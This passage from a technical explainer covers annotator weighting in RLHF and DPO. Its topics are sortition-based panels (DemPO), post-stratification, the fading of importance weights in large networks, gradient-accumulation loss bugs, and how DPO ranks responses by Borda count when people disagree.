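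F1, a measure of accuracy for yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the datasets. Suppose 80 percent of the population finds a tweet offensive, but a model trained on a skewed pool estimates only 70 percent. The model still labels the tweet offensive, so F1 is unchanged. A test that only checks which response a reward model scores higher could miss the same error, because a skewed pool can shrink the gap between two scores without changing which is higher.

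Replication did not help on the full hate-speech data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label, which appears in only 16.7 percent of annotations, and to the design of their simulation. The design also made the calibration measure misleading. For example, if none of the original annotators called a tweet hate speech and $\beta = 0.2$, type A people never apply the label, because their probability of applying it can't go below zero, while type B people apply it 20 percent of the time. The simulated population's true rate is 10 percent, but the calibration measure still compares predictions with the original rate of zero. A model trained on the representative data learns to predict 10 percent and one trained on the most unbalanced data learns to predict 5 percent, so the model trained on worse data gets a better score. In the experiment, the representative data gave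 the worst calibration for $\beta$ between 0.10 and 0.20.

This problem disappears for tweets that 40 to 60 percent of the original annotators had labeled, because neither type reaches 0 or 1. On those tweets, for both offensive language and hate speech, the adjusted and representative data gave similar calibration, and both did better than the unbalanced data.

Post-stratification's main assumption holds by design in the simulation, because people of the same type judge every tweet with the same probabilities. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is hard to know which characteristics affect people's judgments, and that annotators sometimes misreport their own. They recommend finding characteristics that influence both who becomes an annotator and how that person judges, then collecting data on them from annotators and from a reliable survey of the population.

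### A lottery for annotators

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied population weights to real preference data. Their method, DemPO, borrows from sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot. Organizers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of people at random, but some groups, such as college graduates, are usually over-represented among those who volunteer. The organizers then draw a panel from these volunteers to meet quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

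Many panels can satisfy the same quotas, and older selection methods gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXIMIN, an algorithm that chooses the probability of drawing each panel. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. By June 2021, one organization had used it to select more than 40 panels.

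In DemPO, the volunteers are the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable preference data, and the target population is US adults. Sana and colleagues set panel quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to fall within 10 percent of its share of the US population, so a target of 40 percent allowed anything from 36 to 44. They chose panels of 145 people because no larger panel could meet all the quotas.

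LEXIMIN's lottery gives each rater $i$ a selection probability $\pi_i$. These probabilities add up to 145, because every panel has 145 members. Let $L_i$ be the average DPO loss over the $N_i$ comparisons of rater $i$. Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew a single panel $S$ and trained only on its members' comparisons, with each member counting equally:

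$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in S} L_i.$$

For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each one by the selection probability:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i=1}^{1394} \pi_i\,L_i.$$

The Soft Panel loss is the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw. Rater $i$ adds $L_i/145$ to the Hard Panel loss when selected and nothing otherwise, so the rater's average contribution is $\pi_i L_i/145$. Each of the rater's comparisons therefore has a weight proportional to $\pi_i/N_i$ in the Soft Panel loss.

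### Why the weight is not the inverse

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides by a selection probability to correct for a sample in which some members of the population had a better chance of appearing. The Soft Panel multiplies by a selection probability because LEXIMIN selects a representative panel from a skewed pool, so people from under-represented groups need a high chance of selection.

Suppose 4,000 people in a population of 10,000 are college graduates. The pool of volunteers contains 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, but a representative panel of 100 needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates.

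| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of joining the pool, $q$ | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Chance of selection from the pool, $\pi$ | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Share of total weight, unweighted | 80% | 20% |
| Share of total weight, weighting by $\pi$ | 40% | 60% |
| Share of total weight, weighting by $1/\pi$ | 96% | 4% |

Weighting annotators by $\pi$ makes the pool match the population, while weighting them by $1/\pi$ makes the pool's bias worse. Weighting by $1/\pi$ would be correct for a different task, such as using a panel to estimate what the original pool thinks.

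The method still uses an inverse probability, $1/q$, where $q$ is the chance of joining the pool. In the example, $1/q$ is 5 for graduates and 30 for others, and their values of $\pi$ have the same one-to-six ratio. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) based an earlier algorithm on this relationship in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They estimated each volunteer's chance of joining and set the chance of selection nearly proportional to the inverse of that estimate, so that everyone in the population had almost the same chance of reaching the panel. They describe this as reweighting the pool.

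With one characteristic and exact quotas, the Soft Panel is the same as post-stratification. If $n$ people are in the pool and $k$ on the panel, stratum $s$ has $nS_s$ volunteers competing for $kP_s$ seats, so

$$\pi_s = \frac{kP_s}{nS_s} = \frac{k}{n}\,w_s.$$

The Soft Panel therefore also assumes that the annotators in each group resemble the group's members outside the pool. The 10 percent tolerance leaves some of the pool's skew in place. In the example, graduates have the lowest chance of selection, so LEXIMIN would give them 44 seats, the most the tolerance allows, instead of 40.

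### What Sana and colleagues found

Sana and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that had only been pre-trained. They compared the Hard and Soft Panels with the base model, with DPO on all of PRISM, and with DPO on data from 230 US participants whom Kirk and colleagues had selected to resemble the census.

The test used 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and each model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a new random order each time. A model's score below is the average number of the other four models it beat. The passes are approximate.

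| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Full PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

When each of the judge's rankings counts as one vote, Soft beat Full with probability 0.520 (95 percent interval 0.506 to 0.534). Hard beat Full with probability 0.618 and the US subset with probability 0.576. The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the gap between Soft and Full grew with model size, from 0.04 points at 1 billion to 0.08 at 8 billion.

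### Did representation cause the improvement?

The contrast between Soft and Full is the least confounded, because both models were trained on the same comparisons the same number of times. But the Soft Panel both weights raters by $\pi_i$, which adjusts for demographics, and divides by $N_i$, as annotator-equal weighting does. Either change could account for the small advantage. Training a model with only the $1/N_i$ weights would separate their effects.

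The Hard Panel's larger advantage over Full probably came mostly from something other than its expected demographic mix. The Soft Panel's loss is the average of all possible Hard Panel losses, so both methods target the same mix of people, yet Soft gained only about a seventh as much over Full as Hard did. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a model trained on an average loss need not perform like the average of separately trained models.

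Repetition of the training data is one possible explanation for the scores. Sana and colleagues trained every model for 3,538 steps, which meant reusing the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and the US subset's about 12 times. The two models whose data was repeated most also scored highest. None of the models had any chat training beforehand, so extra passes could have improved their answers regardless of who the raters were.

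Sana and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models with less data had changed more during training. The Hard Panel model's parameters had moved about 15 percent farther from their starting values than the Full model's, and the US subset model's had moved about 21 percent farther. They retrained both models with fewer steps, 2,200 for the Hard Panel and 2,100 for the US subset, so that the distances matched. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's lead over the US subset shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32 points. This is good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the ranking. But the shorter runs still repeated the Hard Panel's data about 12 times and the US subset's about 7 times. Training on a random panel of 145 raters, with the same number of steps and the same $1/N_i$ weights, would be a better test of whether the quotas mattered.

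The US subset's results also make it hard to tell what kind of representation helped. Sana and colleagues suggest that the Hard Panel beat the US subset because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of traits. But the Soft Panel uses the same selection probabilities and scored below the US subset. The Hard Panel matched the US on more characteristics than the subset did, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the US and 27 were in the UK, since a retired Christian woman in Mexico could fill the same place in the quotas as one in Ohio.

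These preferences seem to vary by country. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings. Compared with the overall ranking, one model was four places lower among US participants, another was seven places lower in Asia and a third was seven places higher in Africa. Sana and colleagues describe drawing raters from many countries as a compromise, because PRISM has too few Americans to fill a large panel with these quotas.

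Their result may also reflect a lucky draw. They trained on one Hard Panel, and their intervals reflect variation in the questions and the judge's rankings, not in which panel the lottery selected. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 PRISM participants differed considerably on which model was best. They also found that when a small group chose a model for everyone else, choices by 100 white US participants tended to suit the US sample as a whole better than choices by a representative group of 100. But those choices left non-white participants worse off, so a good average score can hide a loss for the people the weights are supposed to help.

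GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, so the results depend on how it interprets the 75 principles. Its rankings were fairly consistent, but repeating a judgment can't reveal a bias that is present every time. It also chose the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time. If length caused this, the Soft Panel could have reached its 52 percent win rate over Full through length alone, by writing the longer answer in about three quarters of their comparisons. The effect is too small to explain the Hard Panel's 62 percent.

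PRISM also limits what reweighting its raters can achieve, because the responses they compared mostly expressed the same values. Zhang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO could not reliably teach models four broad kinds of values from PRISM's prompts and responses. All three methods worked much better with deliberately varied responses to the same prompts.

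## When loss weights change what the model learns

A developer who has chosen annotator weights still has to check that they affect the trained model. The weights may have little effect if annotators agree or if the network memorizes its training data, and a detail of the training code can cancel them completely.

### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose many people vote on one pair of responses, and everyone has the same chance $p$ of picking the concise one. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the concise response minus its score for the long one, and $\bar w$ the average weight of a vote. If the weights are unrelated to the votes, the expected weighted loss per vote is

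$$\bar w\,\big[-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The average weight multiplies the whole expression, so the weights don't change the minimum, which is at $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. They affect only the precision of the estimate. If each of the ten annotators from the survey statistics section favored the concise response 55 percent of the time, the target score difference would be 0.20 under both weightings. With independent votes, the standard error would be about 0.16 under comparison-equal weighting and 0.19 under annotator-equal weighting.

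The same holds across many pairs if one score function describes everyone's choices. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) cites an older result by the statistician Shimodaira that when the model is correct, weights can have no effect and the unweighted fit is the most precise in large samples.

When people disagree, the weights determine the answer. As in the first section, the fitted probability for a single pair is the weighted share of votes $s_w$, so

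$$\Delta = \ln\frac{s_w}{1-s_w}.$$

For the ten annotators' actual votes, this gives the earlier differences of +0.20 when each comparison counts equally and −0.41 when each annotator counts equally. Collecting more votes from the same annotators would not make the two values converge.

The size of the shift depends on the average weight of the votes on each side. Let $a$ be the average weight of the votes for the concise response and $b$ the average weight of the votes against it. Weighting multiplies the odds by $a/b$ and so adds $\ln(a/b)$ to the score difference. When each comparison is weighted by one over its annotator's number of comparisons, $a$ is 0.045 and $b$ is 0.083, because the occasional annotators have larger weights and mostly choose the long response. This makes $\ln(a/b)$ equal to −0.61, which accounts for the entire change in the score difference from 0.20 to −0.41.

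If $a$ equals $b$, weighting does not change the preference probability the model learns. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for a version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose reasoning looks unstable. When weights are independent of the label given the pair, the weighted Bradley-Terry fit still recovers the true preference probability. The weight can therefore depend on the two responses, but not on which one wins. TUR-DPO's weight meets this condition because it uses the average uncertainty of both responses.

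Weights on pairs matter when one score function can't fit all the pairs at once. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) compare this to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the weights determine which parts of the curve the line fits badly.

Abas and colleagues also bound the bias when weights and labels are related. If the weights range from $w_{\min}$ to 1 and a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, the bias is at most $(1-w_{\min})\,\epsilon$, up to a constant. This bound covers labeling errors but not disagreement, so it is zero when no labels are wrong. In the ten-annotator example, nobody makes a mistake, yet the weights move the score difference by 0.61.

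### Why the effect can fade in large networks

Statisticians use importance weighting to make data from one population represent another, and post-stratification is one form of it. Byrd and Lipton tested whether importance weighting works in neural networks with enough parameters to fit every training example.

They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the networks labeled more test pictures as the heavily weighted animal. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship with the share of pictures labeled as dogs. On a typical test picture, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote over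 nine runs of each weighted model raised the 82 percent figure, but the weights clearly made little difference.

The cause is the shape of the loss. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favors the correct answer. When $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 4 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.4, and even a weight of 256 is equivalent to a reduction of only 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by increasing all the margins. As the margins grow, these fixed reductions matter less.

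In linear models, the boundary between the two classes approaches the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on each side. Wang and colleagues explain that weights can't change this limit because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't change which examples are nearest.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights change how fast a linear model approaches this limit but not the limit itself. Their bound on the remaining distance is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. They also proved that weights determine the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate.

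*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, illustrates both results. On two interlocking crescents of points, a linear model couldn't separate the classes, and its boundary still depended on the loss weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated them perfectly and learned to make similar predictions under all the loss weights. On cats and dogs, the weights' effect disappeared after about 230 epochs.

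Vo also trained networks to tell animals from vehicles. Vo found that weights gave no benefit when the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, differed between training and testing. That experiment is uninformative because all the models scored about 50 percent on a two-way choice, including the one trained without any change in the mix.

### Partial remedies

Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights. So does L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters and so keeps the margins from growing without limit. But how much the weights count then depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose it. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't help preserve the weights' effect.

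Wang and colleagues instead changed the loss, replacing its exponential tail with one that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. They proved that weights then affect the final boundary of a linear model. In image experiments, their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by up to 9 percent in test accuracy. In their theory, the weight that works for a class outnumbered 10 to 1 is the cube of that ratio, around 1,000.

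This remedy has a drawback in preference training, because a score difference would no longer be the log-odds of a vote. For example, one loss in this family equals $1/(1+\Delta)$ for positive margins and $1-\Delta$ for negative ones. It gives a response that wins 99 percent of the votes a score lead of about 9, compared with 4.6 under Bradley-Terry. Reinforcement learning would then push much harder toward that response unless the developer adjusted the penalty.

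Weights can also be too weak without being useless. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied models in which only the last layer is retrained, with fewer parameters than examples. They looked for the weight on a minority class that makes the error rates of both classes equal. With a squared loss and normally distributed data, that weight is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

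where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the minority and majority shares and $\delta$ is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For a minority of 20 percent, the usual weight is 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the formula gives 7, and with two or more for every five, no weight equalizes the error rates. Equal error rates are a different goal from matching a population's preferences, so developers can't use this formula to set annotator weights. But it shows that a weight that is correct for unlimited data can be too small for a flexible model.

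Discarding data has a more lasting effect than weighting it. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cats or dogs from the training set, the networks' predictions shifted toward the other animal, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. This matters for the cap on prolific annotators discussed earlier. Keeping a random 1,000 of someone's comparisons produces the same loss on average as keeping them all at a reduced weight, but after many epochs only discarding may still limit that person's influence. Discarding loses data, however, and Stromberg and colleagues found that well-chosen weights worked better when the model couldn't separate the examples.

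### Does this happen in reward models?

These experiments used images, artificial data points and pairs of sentences, not preferences between responses. In the most relevant one, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

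Developers often train reward models for a single epoch, so the model has no chance to memorize a comparison before training on it. Each comparison's weight therefore has its full effect on that update, and annotator weights should matter in ordinary reward modeling. Their effect may still differ from what was intended, because a model that stops after one epoch hasn't reached the minimum of the weighted loss.

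Loss weights are more likely to lose their effect in longer training. DPO has the same logistic loss, and its reference model doesn't stop margins from growing on pairs that the model can separate. A run like DemPO's Hard Panel, with about 20 passes through the data, is closer to the conditions in which this happens.

Conflicting labels preserve the effect of the loss weights only if they are for the same pair of responses. If two people choose differently between the same two responses, no model can fit both labels, and the best score difference remains the log-odds of the weighted vote however long training lasts. Such conflicts can often arise in MultiPref, which has four judgments per comparison, and in the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged.

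In PRISM and Anthropic's data, each prompt has one annotator, so people disagree across similar prompts rather than on identical pairs. A large network can eventually memorize each choice. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by reversing 5 percent of the labels in each class. The underlying classes were no longer separable, but the network could still fit every training label, and the weights still had little effect in the end. If a developer trained on both MultiPref and PRISM for many epochs, the effect of the same annotator weights could therefore last in MultiPref but fade in PRISM.

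### How batching changes the weight of a token

Even in a single epoch, the training code can change the loss weights. When a batch is too large for a processor's memory, developers split it into micro-batches, compute the gradient for each one and add up the results before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once.

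Suppose one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a total loss of $L_1$, and another has 900 tokens with a total loss of $L_2$. A program that averages each one separately and then averages the two results computes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L_1}{100}+\frac{L_2}{900}\right) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{L_1+L_2}{1000}.$$

A token in the first micro-batch then has a weight of 1/200 and a token in the second has a weight of 1/1800, so the first counts nine times as much. The 100 tokens in the first micro-batch get half of the total weight instead of a tenth. In supervised fine-tuning, this favors the annotators who write or choose short answers.

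Common training libraries made this mistake until October 2024. *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), a post by the maintainers of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, credits a developer named Zhaofeng with discovering it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it the week before the post. Unsloth's maintainers reproduced it by splitting each batch of 16 sequences into anywhere from one to 16 micro-batches. Training loss was always higher with more accumulation steps.

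The gap remained when researchers accumulated the gradients at higher numerical precision, which counted against the popular explanation of rounding error. Unsloth's maintainers then removed the division by token count, and all the loss curves matched, which showed that the denominator was causing the gap. They also measured how far the trained parameters ended up from those of the full-batch run. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps increased, and they attributed 0.0068 to rounding. These distances don't measure how much the models' answers changed.

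The faulty loss can be higher or lower than the correct one, depending on the covariance between length and loss per token, just as the gap between the two annotator averages depended on the covariance between volume and taste. If the short micro-batch in the example has a loss of 2 per token and the long one 1, the faulty average is 1.5 and the correct one 1.1. If the losses are reversed, the faulty average is still 1.5, but the correct one is 1.9. The post also argues that the faulty loss is always higher, but its proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, regardless of length.

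The error disappears when all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, as is usual in pre-training, although Unsloth described it as affecting everyone's training, including pre-training. muellerzr (2024), the Hugging Face maintainer whose fix was merged into the company's widely used Transformers library on October 17, reported that full fine-tuning with padded batches did not seem to be affected. muellerzr's test compared four micro-batches of eight sequences with one batch of 32. Token counts vary less between groups of eight than between single sequences, which may explain why the test showed so little difference.

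The fix is to count the tokens in all the micro-batches first, then divide the summed loss by that total. The same correction is needed when several processors share a batch. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, one processor has 52 tokens and the other has 84. If each processor averaged the loss over its own tokens, a token on the first would count 1.6 times as much as one on the second.

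The choice of denominator still varies in reinforcement learning software. *Loss Types*, part of the documentation for the open training library Swift, describes two ways to average the loss over tokens in GRPO training. BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch, and DAPO divides by the number of tokens on all processors. The two are identical on one processor but can weight tokens differently on several.

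In a Hacker News thread on *Bugs in LLM Training*, one commenter called the old behavior a feature because it gave every example equal weight. It did so only when each micro-batch had a single example. With eight examples per micro-batch, each micro-batch gets equal weight, and longer examples within it still count for more. The weight of someone's answer would then depend on the memory of the developer's hardware and on which other answers were in the same micro-batch. Another commenter replied that the corrected loss maximizes the probability of the data, whereas the old one arbitrarily raised some probabilities to higher powers than others.

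### When annotator weights cancel

DPO averages over comparisons, so with equal weights it avoids this problem as long as every micro-batch has the same number of them. Fireworks AI, a company that offers model training as a service, accordingly recommends dividing accumulated gradients by the number of sequences for DPO and by the number of tokens for fine-tuning and GRPO. The problem comes back when comparisons have different weights. A natural way to write the weighted loss for a batch $B$ is

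$$\hat L_B = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i \in B} w_i}.$$

Dividing a batch's weighted loss by the sum of its weights gives a ratio estimator, like the Hájek mean, because that sum varies from batch to batch. If the batch has only one comparison, the loss is $w_i\ell_i/w_i = \ell_i$, and the weight cancels.

By default, PyTorch, the software most developers use to train neural networks, divides the weighted cross-entropy by the sum of the weights in the batch. In the forum thread *Weird Behavior in CrossEntropyLoss*, a user noticed that the class weights had no effect on a batch of one and asked whether this was a bug. In *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, another user asked why the division doesn't use the whole dataset when the weights are meant to balance it. The reply was that the function computes a conventional weighted average, which is true only within each batch.

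The table shows the effect on the ten annotators when the developer intends to weight people equally, assuming the program draws comparisons at random and takes small, plain gradient steps.

| Comparisons per batch | Concise response's share in the trained model | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | +0.20 |
| 2 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 43.2% | −0.27 |
| 8 | 41.4% | −0.35 |
| 32 | 40.3% | −0.39 |
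| All 160 | 40.0% | −0.41 |

With one comparison per batch, the result is exactly the same as with comparison-equal weighting, and the concise response wins. With 32, the error is negligible. But a developer who processes one comparison at a time and accumulates gradients over 32 of them gets the result in the first row, not the fifth, if the program divides by the sum of the weights in each micro-batch. The weights also cancel in batches of any size if each batch contains only one annotator's comparisons, since those comparisons all have the same weight.

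The corrected libraries don't prevent this automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, its training program passes the total number of prediction targets to a custom loss function if the function accepts it. Otherwise, the program divides the loss by the number of accumulation steps. The total counts tokens, not annotator weights, so the developer has to supply the right denominator.

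Dividing every batch's summed weighted loss by the same constant solves the problem. In the example, an occasional annotator's comparison has 4 times the weight of a prolific annotator's, and the average weight is 2.5, so the constant for a batch of eight comparisons is 20. With a constant divisor, the expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on the full weighted dataset.

The disadvantage is that updates vary more in size. With one comparison per batch, a step is 1.6 times its unweighted size when the comparison comes from an occasional annotator and 0.4 times when it comes from a prolific one. A user in the thread *Passing the weights to CrossEntropyLoss correctly* described the same trade-off. Dividing by the weights in the batch lets them affect the direction of a step but not its size. Without the division, steps are much larger for batches that contain a heavily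 weighted class.

A developer can avoid both problems by picking an annotator at random for each draw, then picking one of that person's comparisons at random, and taking an unweighted mean of the losses. The sampling determines how much each annotator counts, so the loss has no weights that could cancel. Over 160 draws, each comparison from an occasional annotator appears 1.6 times on average, and each from a prolific annotator 0.4 times. Repeated examples still lose their extra influence if the network eventually separates the data.

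### What Adam undoes and what it leaves alone

As the section on reinforcement learning noted, AdamW largely undoes a change in the scale of the whole loss. So does the older Adam, on which it is based. For each parameter, both keep a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and another, $\hat v$, of its square. Leaving out weight decay, the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

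where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by 10, so the update hardly changes. It therefore makes little difference whether a developer divides every batch by 20 or by 2,000.

The cancellation is incomplete if a separate penalty keeps its old scale or if $\epsilon$ isn't negligible. PyTorch's default for $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning programs use $10^{-5}$ and that papers often don't report the value. For a parameter with a steady gradient of $10^{-4}$, dividing the loss by 10 reduces the update by less than 0.1 percent when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and by 45 percent when it is $10^{-5}$.

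Relative weights still matter under Adam when comparisons pull the same parameter in different directions. Training adds up the weighted gradients before Adam rescales the sum, so the weights have already determined which direction prevails.

Adam can still weaken relative weights if the comparisons are grouped by weight. With PyTorch's default settings, the running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. If training spends 10,000 updates on the prolific annotators' comparisons and the next 10,000 on the occasional annotators', Adam adjusts to the size of each group's gradients, so the occasional annotators' fourfold weight has little effect on the size of the steps. Shuffling the comparisons prevents this.

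The same thing can happen when a parameter affects only one group's prompts. Halving that group's weight halves every gradient for the parameter, and Adam cancels the change. Other groups' prompts don't affect the parameter's best value, so the weight could only have changed how quickly the model learned it. That speed can matter in a single epoch, but most of a language model's parameters affect many kinds of prompts, so this exception is probably small.

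## What equal weights leave undecided when people disagree

Suppose a developer has solved every problem described so far. The annotators match the target population after reweighting, each person has the intended weight, and the training code preserves it. Then, for any two responses, the weighted share of votes for one equals the share of the population that would pick it over the other.

If those were the only two responses, that share would settle the matter, because the score difference would be its logit. But a prompt has many possible responses, and the loss has to turn all the pairwise shares into one score per response. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot in the loss function". Different ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners.

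### How a Bradley-Terry model ranks many responses

Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the share of the population that prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and let $D(y')$ be the sampling share of $y'$, meaning how often it appears among the responses in the preference data. The normalized Borda count of $y$ is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\text{NBC}(y) = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,p(y \succ y').$$

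A response compared with itself counts as half a win. The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO ranks responses by this count, adapting an earlier result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. The reason is in the derivative of the loss. With unlimited data and a free score $r(y)$ for every response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each response satisfies

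$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,p(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big).$$

The left side is the normalized Borda count, and the right side is the same average computed from the fitted scores. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher count must have a higher score. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a similar equation for reward models trained with a penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a term to the equation but doesn't change the order of the responses.

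In DPO, the score is the implied reward, so the count determines how much training raises or lowers each response's probability relative to the reference model. If everyone had the same values, the order would match those values whatever the sampling shares were, but when people differ, the order can depend on which alternatives happened to be in the data.

### The same people, a different winner

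Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and three responses. Each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on their own group's values.

| Response | Value to group A | Value to group B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

$y_2$ beats $y_1$ with 50.2 percent of the vote when the two are compared directly. But $y_1$ wins 57.5 percent against $y_3$, while $y_2$ wins only 52.0 percent, so $y_1$ looks better relative to $y_2$ the more often $y_3$ appears in the data.

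| Sampling share of $y_3$ | Count for $y_1$ | Count for $y_2$ | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | $y_2$ |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | $y_1$ |
| 33% (all equal) | 0.524 | 0.507 | $y_1$ |

The lead changes at a sampling share of about 3.7 percent, even though both groups have equal weight in every row and everyone's preferences stay the same. More data wouldn't prevent this, because these counts are already calculated as if every pair had unlimited votes.

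The margins are tiny, so the flip matters only if training magnifies it. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raises the odds of $y_2$ over $y_1$ by about 4 percent in the first row, lowers them by less than 1 percent in the second, and roughly halves them with equal sampling. A model that maximized average value at the same $\beta$ would multiply those odds by about 150. The larger problem is therefore that the votes are nearly even despite a clear difference in average value. The flip itself becomes serious when the penalty for moving away from the reference model is very weak, because nearly all the probability then goes to whichever response ranks first.

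Adding a response can have the same effect as sampling an existing one more often. If the data contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$, $y_2$ leads. If the developer adds a third response that both groups value at 2 and samples all three equally, $y_1$ leads 0.62 to 0.55.

In practice, the sampling shares depend on which language model wrote the responses. Models seldom write some kinds of answers, such as those favoring traditional values in Zhang and colleagues' study. Other answers are therefore seldom compared with these, so the results of such comparisons hardly affect the other answers' scores.

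Shirali and colleagues also looked for this sensitivity in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers divided the participants into Republicans (45 percent), Democrats (48 percent) and others (7 percent), and estimated how much each group valued each option. With equal sampling, C had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. D had the highest average value. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options was enough to change which one had the highest Borda count.

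Changing the sampling shares could reorder the options in 306 of 1,519 survey questions (20 percent) and change the top option in 136. In half of those 306, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough to change the order. No choice of sampling shares would have changed the order in the remaining questions.

The evidence here supports the sensitivity to sampling better than it supports the claim that D is the best answer on average. Shirali and colleagues estimated values by assuming that everyone in a political group shares them, so that a split within the group reflects how close the options are. But a group could instead split because its members have different values. The options were also fixed survey answers, and an open-ended prompt allows far more alternatives.

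### Votes and the strength of preferences

Borda counts and average values differ because each person casts one vote in a comparison, however much they care. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with a response that 90 percent of people slightly prefer to a plain alternative and 10 percent find offensive. The majority values the offensive response at 1 and the minority values it at −10, while both groups value the alternative at 0.5. The alternative has the higher average value, 0.5 against −0.1, but the offensive response wins 56 percent of the votes.

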